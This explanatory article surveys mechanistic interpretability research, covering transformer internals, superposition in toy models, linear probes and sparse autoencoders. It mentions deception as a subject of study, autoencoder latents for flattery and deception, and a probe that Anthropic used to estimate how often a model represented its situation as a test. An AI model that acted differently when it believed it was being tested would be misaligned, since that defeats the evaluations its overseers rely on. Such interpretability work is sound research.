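# Features, circuits and training dynamics: the levels of mechanistic interpretability research

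## What the three levels of study are

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does from its internal workings. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose settings are called weights. A large network has billions of them. Engineers design the automatic training procedure that sets the weights, but nobody writes the weights themselves. The people who build a network can therefore run and copy it without being able to explain how it turns an input into an output. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared working this out to turning a compiled program, which only a machine can read easily, back into source code.

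Researchers in mechanistic interpretability mostly study what a network represents, how it computes with what it represents, or how both came about during training. These subjects are usually called features, circuits and training dynamics, respectively.

Researchers disagree about what counts as mechanistic interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey, reserves the word "mechanistic" for studies that examine a network's internals and intervene on them to establish cause and effect. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou et al., 2024) counts any work that describes a model's internals. This wider definition includes a lot of purely observational research. Barez and colleagues cover that research too, because it often supplies the targets for later interventions.

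### Inside a transformer

The transformer is the network design behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and most recent work in the field is about transformers. A transformer language model takes the text so far and scores every possible next piece of text.

The model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. "Dursley", for example, might become "D", "urs" and "ley". For each token the model looks up a learned list of numbers, called the embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running list of numbers at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. This list holds hundreds of numbers in a small model and can reach tens of thousands in a large one. An activation is any number or list of numbers that the network computes while processing an input. Activations change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed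 once training ends.

Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part (short for multilayer perceptron). If h is the residual stream as it enters the layer, then, leaving out a rescaling step, the layer computes

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and passes h″ on.

The attention part consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Each head multiplies the stream at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the match scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to average the values. A fourth matrix converts the result into an addition to the stream at the current position. Heads are the only parts of the model that carry information from one position to another. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that different matrices determine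 where a head draws information from and what information it carries, so researchers can study the two separately.

The MLP works on one position at a time. In its classic form,

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where W₁ expands the stream into a longer list, typically four times as long, σ is a simple nonlinear function (replacing every negative number with zero, for instance), and W₂ brings the list back to its old length. The constants b₁ and b₂ are also learned. Each entry in the longer list is the activation of one neuron.

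After the last layer (GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96), one more matrix turns the stream at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and a standard formula converts them into probabilities.

Because every part adds its result to the stream, the final stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the heads and MLPs. Researchers can measure how much one term contributed to a logit, or remove the term. But the terms depend on one another, so removing an early one changes what the later parts compute. The stream also has no natural axes. If you rotated its coordinates and adjusted the matrices around it to match, the outputs would be exactly the same, so there is no particular reason for any single number in the stream to mean something by itself. Researchers therefore often look for meaning in directions, which are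 weighted combinations of the numbers. MLP neurons do have natural axes, because σ acts on each neuron separately.

Training starts from random weights. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list what goes into it: an architecture, a dataset, a task in the form of a loss to reduce, and a learning rule. For a language model the loss is a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the token that actually came next. The gradient ∇L gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up. Gradient descent moves all the weights a small step the other way,

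θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

where θ stands for the weights and η for the step size, and then repeats this an enormous number of times. Nothing in the rule mentions features or circuits. Researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient along the way, and for that reason Simon and colleagues locate the difficulty in the complexity of the process and not in any lack of access to it.

### One behaviour, three questions

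A language model given the sequence A B C A B, where the letters stand for arbitrary tokens, will often predict C. In ordinary text, the same ability lets a model continue a second "Mr D" with "urs" if "Mr D urs ley" appeared earlier. General knowledge of English cannot fully explain this, because Elhage and colleagues gave a small model repeated sequences of random tokens, where statistics about which words tend to follow others could not help, and certain attention heads still attended to the right earlier position.

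Researchers studying features ask what the model represents when it reaches the second B. Some information about the earlier stretch must have entered the stream at that position, perhaps "the token after the last B was C". At the position of the first C there may be something like "the token before this one was B". Each of these is a candidate feature, meaning a property of the input or of the ongoing computation that the network represents. Calling something a feature is a hypothesis about the network. Researchers disagree on what would confirm it, and a candidate can meet one of their criteria but not another. Rai and colleagues require a property that humans can interpret. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, require a unit that does not break down into simpler independent factors, whether or not people have a word for it. Barez and colleagues require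 a geometric structure in the activations that both predicts a concept and causally affects behaviour connected with it.

Finding the feature doesn't show how the information got there or whether the prediction depends on it. At the level of circuits, researchers try to identify which parts of the network produce the prediction. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out an identifiable computation. In this example, the core of the circuit is a pair of attention heads in different layers. The earlier head marks each position with the token before it, which lets the later one, an induction head, find C and raise its logit. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers.

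Researchers who study training dynamics ask when and why these parts formed. They use checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, and runs that differ only in their seed, the starting value for the random choices. Early checkpoints predict from token frequencies and gain nothing from the earlier A B; the ability to use it then develops within a short stretch of training. Nobody can determine from the finished model alone what caused this change or whether different training text would have prevented it.

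### Where the division came from

The scheme goes back to *Zoom In*, an essay about image recognition by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020). After spending thousands of hours on the neurons of InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, they made three claims. The first is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions. The second is that weights connect features into circuits. The third, which they named universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. They called these claims "deliberately speculative" and modeled them on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong.

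Their third claim, universality, had the least support. They called the evidence anecdotal. Detectors for curves, and for boundaries between fine and coarse texture, had appeared in several image networks. They thought circuits research could survive if universality proved false, though researchers would then have to pick a few important models and study each separately.

When researchers began studying language models, they used "circuit" more loosely. In *Zoom In*, a circuit's nodes were features and its edges were the weights between adjacent layers. Rai and colleagues describe later studies in which whole attention heads and MLPs could also be nodes. A researcher can find a circuit made of these components without having identified any features.

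The third level changed more slowly, from universality to learning dynamics. Rai and colleagues keep universality as the third level and list learning dynamics among the field's findings. Bereska and Gavves order the core concepts as features, representation, computation and emergence, but by emergence they mean things like internal world models and simulated agents, not the course of training. By 2026, Barez and colleagues had made learning dynamics a major part of their survey, alongside features and circuits. Universality is still relevant, but it works better as a question to ask at every level, namely whether the same feature, circuit or order of formation appears in another model.

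### Marr's levels

Neuroscience has an older set of three levels that is easy to confuse with this one. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished the computational level (what problem the system solves), the algorithmic level (what representations and steps it uses) and the implementational level (what physical parts it runs on). *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg et al., 2024) recommends this scheme to interpretability researchers and illustrates it with a cash register. At the computational level, the register performs addition. At the algorithmic level, it might add decimal numerals digit by digit, starting with the ones and carrying. At the implementational level, gears or silicon might carry out those steps.

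Marr's three levels are kinds of explanation, and all three describe the same behaviour of the same system. When a model is given A B C A B, for example, the first explanation is that it continues repeated sequences, the second is that it finds the earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed, and the third is that particular heads do this. Features, circuits and training dynamics are instead different things to study, so a single paper on a circuit may offer explanations at all three of Marr's levels. Distinguishing Marr's levels is useful when two models run the same algorithm on different heads, because they then match at one level and differ at another.

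He et al. argue that the levels constrain each other. Knowing the task narrows the range of plausible algorithms, and knowing the hardware rules some of them out, just as having only one layer rules out induction heads. They also complain that most interpretability research has concentrated on implementation, leaving the computational level relatively underexplored. This hardly matters for studying repeated sequences, where the task is obvious, but it matters a great deal for deception, because a researcher needs a definition of lying that applies to a machine before looking for the parts responsible. Marr's scheme also doesn't cover a system's history. He et al. briefly mention the four questions that the ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen asked about animal behaviour. One of these, how the behaviour develops over an individual's life, is much closer to the subject of training dynamics.

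### How the levels depend on one another

A circuit is hard to interpret when the units it connects don't each have a single meaning. InceptionV1, for example, contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Neurons that respond to several seemingly unrelated things are called polysemantic. Olah and colleagues pointed out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which can't be examined individually. They suggested that polysemantic neurons result from superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap.

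The study of features also depends on the study of circuits, because evidence about what makes a neuron fire is stronger when the neuron's connections agree with it. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that their curve detectors really detect curves, and three of them came from circuits. The incoming weights implement a sensible procedure for detecting curves, the later neurons that use the detectors respond to things like circles and spirals, and when the researchers set the weights by hand according to their understanding, the result behaved much like the original.

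To study how a mechanism develops during training, researchers usually analyze it in the trained model first. From that analysis they derive a progress measure, a quantity computed from the model's internals that tracks the mechanism as it forms, and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. If their account of the final circuit were mistaken, the measure would track something other than the mechanism.

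Studying training can also correct conclusions about features and circuits. Barez and colleagues take up an argument by Naomi Saphra, a co-author of their survey, that analyzing only the last checkpoint risks mistaking a structure's function or origin. Suppose a head in the finished model has exactly the attention pattern that the theory of A B C A B predicts. The final weights don't show when the head formed or whether other training runs produce it. If checkpoints show that the model could continue repeats long before the head formed, the head cannot be what first gave it that ability. If other seeds produce equally good models without such a head, it may be an accident of one run.

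### Correlation, intervention and other evidence

Suppose a researcher trains a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as its input, and the probe can predict from the stream at the second B that C followed the first B. The stream evidently contains that information, but the model may not use it, because a network can carry information that no later part uses. Observation of this kind, which includes looking at attention patterns and at the inputs that activate a neuron most, yields correlations. It takes little effort and often shows researchers where to look further.

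An intervention changes something inside the network and measures what happens to the output. Write M for a score of the output, such as the logit of C minus the logit of some rival token. The effect of a set of components S on an input x is then

effect = M(normal run on x) − M(run on x with the activations of S replaced)

and the methods differ in the replacement. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average. Activation patching copies in an activation from another run. If the other run was on A B D A B, and copying one head's output across moves the prediction from C towards D, that head's output affects which token the model repeats. A related method, steering, adds or subtracts a direction in the activations to change behaviour.

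Interventions support stronger claims than probes do, but each result holds only for the change, inputs and checkpoint tested. Barez and colleagues warn that a steering direction can act on several features at once, or through an unintended pathway, and still produce the desired behaviour. They also distinguish between necessary and sufficient circuits. A circuit is necessary if removing it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour while the rest of the network runs on activations from a different input. A circuit that passes one of these tests may fail the other.

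Some evidence comes from theory and toy models, which are networks small enough to analyse completely, rather than from trained language models. This evidence can establish what can happen under stated assumptions, but not that it does happen in a model with billions of weights. In tests against a known answer, researchers build or choose a network whose correct explanation they already have, and check whether a method recovers it. This is the most direct check on a method, but such networks are mostly small or artificial. Case reports, in which a team investigates one behaviour of one deployed model, are the most realistic evidence but also the most selective. Barez and colleagues complain that published work often shows carefully chosen examples and leaves out the failures, so a reader of a striking case usually cannot tell how many other attempts failed.

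## Toy models of how features share space

Olah and colleagues proposed superposition to explain polysemantic neurons before anyone had clearly shown that a network could store features that way. In 2022, researchers demonstrated it in networks small enough for them to inspect every weight.

### Features as directions

The superposition hypothesis builds on the linear representation hypothesis, which says that a network represents a feature as a direction in its activations and the feature's strength as the length along that direction. When several features are present, their contributions add up. For n features with strengths x₁ to xₙ and directions w₁ to wₙ, the activations are

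h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) stresses that although features may be represented linearly, as directions, a feature's strength is almost certainly a nonlinear function of the input and may take many layers to compute. The best-known evidence for directions comes from word embeddings, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". Directions also suit neural networks because most of their arithmetic is linear, and a later layer can read a feature by taking a fixed weighted sum of the activations.

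The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates a weak version of the hypothesis, that some features are directions, from a strong version, that all features are. Researchers have found counterexamples to the strong version, including quantities that a model represents along a curve, but superposition requires only the weak version.

A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to each other. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more than m features by using directions that are nearly at right angles. The price is interference. If all directions have length one, reading feature i along its own direction gives

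wᵢ·h = xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ

so the reading picks up a little of every other active feature. No arrangement avoids this entirely. Among n directions in m dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by √((n−m)/(m(n−1))) or more, which is about 1/√m when n is much larger than m. With 1,000 dimensions that is only about 0.03, but many small overlaps add up if many features are active at once. The hypothesis therefore relies on sparsity, meaning that each feature is absent from most inputs. This is plausible for language. Elhage and colleagues note that language models know about several of the paper's own authors, whose names presumably turn up in far fewer than one in a million tokens.

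### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose three features are each either on (1) or off (0), and a network has two numbers to store them in. Point the three directions 120 degrees apart, so that any two have a dot product of −0.5. The network tries to recover the features as

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx)

where the columns of W are the three directions and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

If only the first feature is on, WᵀWx is (1, −0.5, −0.5). ReLU sets the two negative numbers to zero, which recovers x exactly. If the first two features are on, WᵀWx is (0.5, 0.5, −1). After ReLU, each active feature comes out as 0.5 instead of 1, for a total squared error of 0.5. If all three are on, the directions cancel and h is zero, so the squared error is 3. Because h is also zero when all three are off, no decoder could tell the two cases apart.

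Now let each feature be on independently with probability p. Exactly two are on with probability 3p²(1−p) and all three with probability p³, so the expected squared error is

0.5 × 3p²(1−p) + 3p³ = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

The alternative is to give two features a dimension each and always output zero for the third, which gives a loss of p. Sharing has a lower loss than this when p is below about 0.46. A compromise puts two features in opposite directions along one dimension and gives the third its own. It fails only when both paired features are on, and its loss is 2p².

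| Chance p that a feature is on | Drop the third feature | One opposite pair | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.864 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.336 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.0165 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.00015 |

Dropping a feature gives the lowest loss when p is above 1/2, the pair when p is between 1/3 and 1/2, and the triangle when p is below 1/3. These figures assume the network has no biases. With a bias, the network could output p for the dropped feature, which would lower the loss from dropping it to p − p². The triangle would then beat dropping only when p is below 1/3.

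The gain depends entirely on the ReLU. Without it, a single active feature produces two errors of −0.5, and the triangle's loss is 1.5p + 1.5p², which is more than p however rare the features are. Elhage and colleagues show more generally that a linear model never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions.

### What training finds

The triangle above was a choice made by hand. To see whether gradient descent would find such arrangements unaided, Elhage and colleagues trained the model

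x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

on synthetic data. W squeezes n features into m numbers, and its transpose expands them again. Each feature was zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The loss was Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The experimenters varied the sparsity S and the importances.

One experiment used 20 features and five dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always active, the model represented the five most important and left out the rest. As the features became sparser, it represented more than five by letting some overlap, with the less important ones overlapping first. A version without the ReLU represented only five at every level of sparsity. Researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research reproduced the basic results.

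The team trained models with two features and a single dimension, varying the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 times that of the first, and varying how often both were active. In the resulting phase diagram, the second feature is either ignored, stored opposite the first, or given the dimension to itself. The boundaries between these regions look sharp. This may be because, as in the worked example, each arrangement has its own loss curve, and the best arrangement switches abruptly where two curves cross. But the diagram depends on the details of the model. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, leaving out biases, and found that the best weights shift smoothly in some places. He also found a region where both features are common and important and get almost the same direction. Redwood's researchers got quite different diagrams with other activation functions.

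With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the arrangements turned out to be geometric. Elhage and colleagues measured the fraction of a dimension that each feature gets,

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length one. In the triangle this is 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔. The trained features clustered at ¾ (the corners of a tetrahedron), ⅔ (triangles), ½ (opposite pairs), ⅖ (pentagons) and ⅜ (a twisted cube called a square antiprism). Separate shapes sat at right angles to one another, so features interfered only within their own shape. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) proves that features must divide up like this if their fractions add up to all the available dimensions, a condition that trained toy models come close to meeting.

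The original team suspected that these shapes were "too elegant to be true" and partly a quirk of their model. That suspicion looks right, because Shi and colleagues describe a similar toy model with a different loss in which features tend to form one large shared block. Correlations between features also distort the shapes. Features that often occur together are at right angles if there is room and side by side if there isn't. Features that rarely occur together tend to be opposite each other.

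Later theory deals with much larger numbers of features, where individual shapes matter less. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the same model on 10,000 equally important and equally frequent features, about 50 of them active at a time. Narrow models represented some features and gave the rest almost no weight, even though nothing distinguished one feature from another. The represented share rose smoothly with width until, at a critical width, every feature was in. That width grows roughly as

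E log(n/E)

where E is the average number of features active at once. So a layer has to widen almost in step with the number of simultaneous features, while the total number matters only through a logarithm.

These experiments show that, given sparse features and a ReLU, gradient descent can find solutions in which features outnumber dimensions. The researchers can be sure of this because they made the features themselves, but for the same reason the experiments cannot show that language models do it too. The toy model only has to copy a list of features it is given, whereas a language model has to predict the next token from the tokens it receives, and nobody has a list of its features to check against. Barez and colleagues still list superposition among the field's core hypotheses.

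### Superposition and polysemanticity

Polysemanticity is an observation about what neurons respond to, and superposition is one possible explanation for it, so not every polysemantic neuron is evidence for superposition. Shi and colleagues give a simple example of polysemanticity without superposition. Two neurons start out representing one feature each, and then both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere and rotating back recovers them completely.

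Training can also mix features when a network has room to separate them. The survey describes work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on networks wide enough to give every feature its own neuron. Random starting weights sometimes put several features on the same neuron, and a training penalty that favours sparse activity can keep them there. Conversely, superposition can occur where it makes little sense to speak of neurons, such as in the residual stream, which has no natural axes. Nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained language model comes from superposition and how much from this other kind of mixing.

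Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition without mentioning neurons. The feature directions must overlap, and a single decoder must be able to recover every feature to within a stated error. Whether this is possible depends on the type of decoder. If two on/off features share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions, a ReLU decoder recovers both almost perfectly once they are rare enough, but the best linear decoder never explains more than half of the variation in either. A poor linear probe score is therefore not enough to conclude that a feature is missing, because the network's nonlinear layers may still be able to recover it.

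*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) tests compression in a setting closer to real language, where the units being compressed are still known. The researchers trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories, allowing only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at a time. Most of these neurons had a recognisable meaning, such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story. Given a written description of a neuron, another language model was right 87% of the time about which passages activated it, compared with 61% for an ordinary model with the same loss. The researchers then trained a dense layer to imitate a sparse one, and each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse layer's neurons. This is good evidence that compression produces polysemantic neurons in a model of real text. But the researchers imposed the compression, so the result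 doesn't show that ordinary training starts from a similar set of clean units.

### Storing features and computing with them

In the experiments so far, the network only has to store features and reconstruct them, but a useful layer must also compute new features from them. Elhage and colleagues tested this by training networks to output the absolute value of each feature. Without sharing, this takes two neurons per feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so their 40 neurons could have covered 20 features. When the features were sparse, the network covered more by sharing neurons. In one small network the team analyzed, a neuron responded to two features with unequal weights, so that one disturbed the other's output but not the reverse. Another neuron pushed the disturbed output below zero, where the final ReLU removed the error.

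A network needs to be much wider to compute with features than to store them. Shi and colleagues summarise bounds by Adler and Shavit (2024) for on/off features, where the task is to report whether both features in particular pairs are on. If only a few features are active at a time, the width needed to store them grows with the logarithm of their number, while the width needed to compute with them grows at least as fast as the square root. Having a hundred times as many features adds a fixed amount to the storage width but multiplies the computing width by more than ten. The computing bound applies to a design that must handle any list of pairs, so a network for one particular list may need less width.

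It has been harder to establish whether training finds such solutions. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 features. The loss was lower than if the network had computed 50 features perfectly and ignored the others, which looked like computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then showed that the set-up had accidentally mixed the features in the target and that the advantage vanished without the mixing, so the low loss alone was poor evidence. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained on the clean target and got a network that computed half the features and ignored the rest. The network shared neurons between features only when they replaced squared error with a loss that penalizes large errors more heavily, and each feature then used five to seven neurons.

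Shi and colleagues cite a proof by Hänni and colleagues (2024) that some networks with random weights already contain a readable signal for every pair of features. A probe can therefore find a feature that appears to be computed, even though training never produced it and no later layer uses it.

### Superposition and scaling

Loss falls as language models get larger, following a fairly regular curve called a scaling law. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, propose that superposition is part of the reason. They used the toy model with features of unequal frequency and controlled how much the features overlapped by adjusting a training term that shrinks or grows the weights.

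With little superposition, the model represents the most frequent features and ignores the others. Its loss is roughly the total frequency of the ignored features, so how the loss falls with width depends on the data. With strong superposition, the model represents every feature, and the loss comes from interference between them. In a model of width m, the squared overlaps between many feature directions average about 1/m, so doubling the width roughly halves the loss. This relationship held for quite different frequency distributions, as long as they weren't too skewed. Guo and colleagues later found that the 1/m rule applies only above their critical width, and that extra width helps much less below it.

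Liu and colleagues compared this with four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and examined the matrix that turns the final residual stream into logits. The squared overlaps between its rows fell roughly as 1/m. After they subtracted a part of the loss that doesn't depend on model size, the rest fell as (1/m)^(0.91 ± 0.04), close to the predicted exponent of 1.

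That is a success for such a simple model, but it is weak evidence about the cause. The output matrix has one row per token and far more tokens than dimensions, so the rows had to overlap unless the model gave most tokens almost no weight. Their overlap is little evidence about the intermediate layers, which the study did not measure. Wider models also tend to be deeper, and the study had to assume that the loss from processing in the layers shrinks at a similar rate. A stronger test would change the amount of interference in a language model and check whether the loss changes as predicted.

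### Comparing networks

Superposition also complicates universality, the question of whether different networks learn the same features. Two networks could represent the same features with different combinations of neurons, so comparing their neurons would make the networks look unrelated.

In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) trained pairs of toy networks that differed only in their random seed. Each network had 8, 16 or 32 neurons to represent 64 features. Even for the features that both networks represented, almost no neuron had a counterpart in the other network with a correlation above 0.5.

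Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) proved in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* that two standard similarity scores depend on the overlaps between feature directions, WᵀW, in each network. If two networks pack the same n features into m dimensions in unrelated random ways, their expected score is about m/n when m is much smaller than n. With 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, they would score about 0.1 out of 1 despite representing identical features. In simulations, such a pair could score lower than two less compressed networks that shared only some of their features. Real networks trained on the same data may pack features in related ways, which would raise their scores.

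A low score on raw activations is therefore weak evidence against universality. A natural remedy is to separate the features first, for instance with a sparse autoencoder, and then compare them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Longon and colleagues found that comparing features this way raised the scores of their 16- and 32-neuron pairs but lowered the score of the 8-neuron pair, possibly because the two 8-neuron networks had few features in common. In image classifiers, the method raised the scores at both layers they tested in a vision transformer and at a late layer of ResNet50, an older design, but lowered the score at a middle layer of ResNet50.

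## Reading features from trained language models

Researchers have to infer a trained language model's features from its activations. The methods differ in how much researchers must specify beforehand. They name the property they are looking for when they use a linear probe. With a sparse autoencoder, they set the size and sparsity of a dictionary and find out later what its entries respond to. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026, needs little more than a sample of text, because its readings are always tokens from the model's vocabulary.

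### Linear probes

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents that a sentence is in the past tense. The researcher runs labelled sentences through the model and records the residual stream h at one layer, at the last token of each sentence. A linear probe turns h into a probability,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. Training raises p for the past-tense sentences and lowers it for the others. It changes only w and b, never the model. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on new sentences. A cheaper version needs no training: average h over the past-tense sentences, subtract the average over the rest, and use the difference as w.

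Barez and colleagues describe 2016 to 2019 as the most productive period for this work. In those years, researchers tested whether they could read syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length from a layer's activations, and very often they could.

One reason to keep a probe linear is that a more flexible classifier might compute the answer itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word an arbitrary label that there was no reason to expect the network to represent. Small neural networks used as probes learned these labels almost as well as real parts of speech, while linear probes did much worse on them.

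Linear probes, too, can read information that a model does not need for its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which properties such as tense did not help. Probes could still read those properties from the activations. This is not very surprising, since the words themselves indicate tense.

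What a probe detects also depends on the examples used to train it. If most of the past-tense sentences came from novels, the probe may have learned to detect fiction. Astral Codex Ten, a blog, points out that a model might have separate directions for cats as pets, cats in biology and cats as a metaphor, and that a probe trained on one kind of text could miss the others. Probes remain popular because they take very little compute to run. Anthropic used one on Claude Mythos Preview, for example, to estimate how often the model represented its situation as a test.

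### Sparse autoencoders

With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the researcher doesn't have to guess which concepts to look for. An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation h into a much longer list f, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild h from f:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each entry of f is the strength of one latent, and the matching column of W_dec is that latent's direction. Training minimises

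‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

over millions or billions of recorded activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which makes it costly to use many latents at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. The columns of W_dec have a fixed length, because otherwise the SAE could avoid the penalty by making f tiny and the columns huge.

The toy model's three directions, 120 degrees apart, make a convenient dictionary for an SAE. The encoder and decoder both use d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87), with encoder biases of −0.1, no decoder bias and λ = 0.2. For the activation h = (1.9, 0.1), the dot products with the three directions are 1.9, −0.86 and −1.04. After the bias and the ReLU, f is (1.8, 0, 0), so only the first latent is active and the decoder returns (1.8, 0). The squared error is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, the penalty is 0.2 × 1.8 = 0.36,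 and the total is 0.38.

A strength of 1.9 would have halved the error to 0.01, but the total would have risen to 0.39. The penalty therefore makes an SAE underestimate how strongly its latents are active. Two later variants avoid this. A TopK SAE has no penalty on strength; it keeps the k largest entries of f and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent its own learned threshold, zeroes anything below it, and penalises the number of active latents instead of their total strength.

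In this example the right directions were already in place. In a real SAE the directions start out random, and training has to find the right ones. Researchers hope that if the model builds its activations from a few features at a time, the dictionary with the lowest loss will consist of those features. The loss doesn't guarantee this, because it measures only reconstruction and sparsity.

The latents also have no labels. Researchers usually collect the passages on which a latent is most active, look for what they have in common, and often have another language model write the description. This description covers only what activates the latent. *Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026) also examines the latent's decoder direction to see which outputs the latent promotes, both directly and through later parts of the model. These outputs can differ from the text that activates the latent.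 For example, a latent that responds to an opening quotation mark might mainly promote words that begin a speech.

### From 512 neurons to GPT-4

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) applied SAEs to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to about 131,000 latents, and they studied one with 4,096 in detail. It contained latents for Arabic script, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. No single neuron picked out Arabic script as cleanly as the Arabic latent did. A blinded rater gave the latents much higher interpretability scores than the neurons.

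The dictionary's size affected which features it contained. The smallest dictionary had one latent for base64, and the 4,096-latent one had three, including one for base64 strings that encode ordinary text. The team called this feature splitting. This splitting makes it hard to say how many features a model has, because the count depends partly on the dictionary size the researchers chose.

Seven months later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. Fewer than 300 latents were active on a typical token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many latents were abstract. One for the Golden Gate Bridge responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to photographs of it,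 although the SAE had been trained only on text. Other latents responded to bugs in code, flattery and deception.

The largest dictionary was still far from complete. Sonnet could list every London borough, but the team found latents for only about 60% of them, and the missing boroughs tended to be the ones that appear least often in text. About 65% of the 34 million latents were also "dead", meaning they never activated in a sample of ten million tokens.

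In June 2024 Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, which described a TopK dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4. The dictionary had far fewer dead latents, about 7%, and the researchers found that reconstruction error fell smoothly as dictionaries grew. But the dictionary evidently left out information that GPT-4 uses. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, its predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

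Few outside groups could afford to train dictionaries like these, so Google DeepMind released its own. Gemma Scope (2024) provided more than 400 JumpReLU SAEs for the open Gemma 2 models. Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It also includes transcoders, which are related tools that approximate what an MLP computes.

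Newer SAE variants change what the dictionary describes. An ordinary SAE produces a set of latents for every token, so a long reply can yield many thousands of readings, often about punctuation or grammar. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, instead trained an SAE on the residual stream averaged over a whole turn of conversation, using the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. In one conversation, the model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9. The strongest latents of an ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE had one for incorrect answers to number puzzles.

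Given only descriptions of the active latents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right turn out of ten 95% of the time with the ordinary SAE and 74% with the averaged one. But it preferred the averaged latents as a complete description of the turn 77% of the time. Averaging seems to summarise a conversation well but lose detail. Sonnet was comparing descriptions with text, so its preferences aren't evidence that the model the SAEs were trained on uses these latents.

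In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik and colleagues (2025) tried to make the computation sparse as well as the activations, so that each latent after a layer's computation would depend on only a few of the latents before it. They found more of this sparsity in trained language models than in the same models with random weights, which suggests that training produced some of the structure, rather than the SAE imposing all of it.

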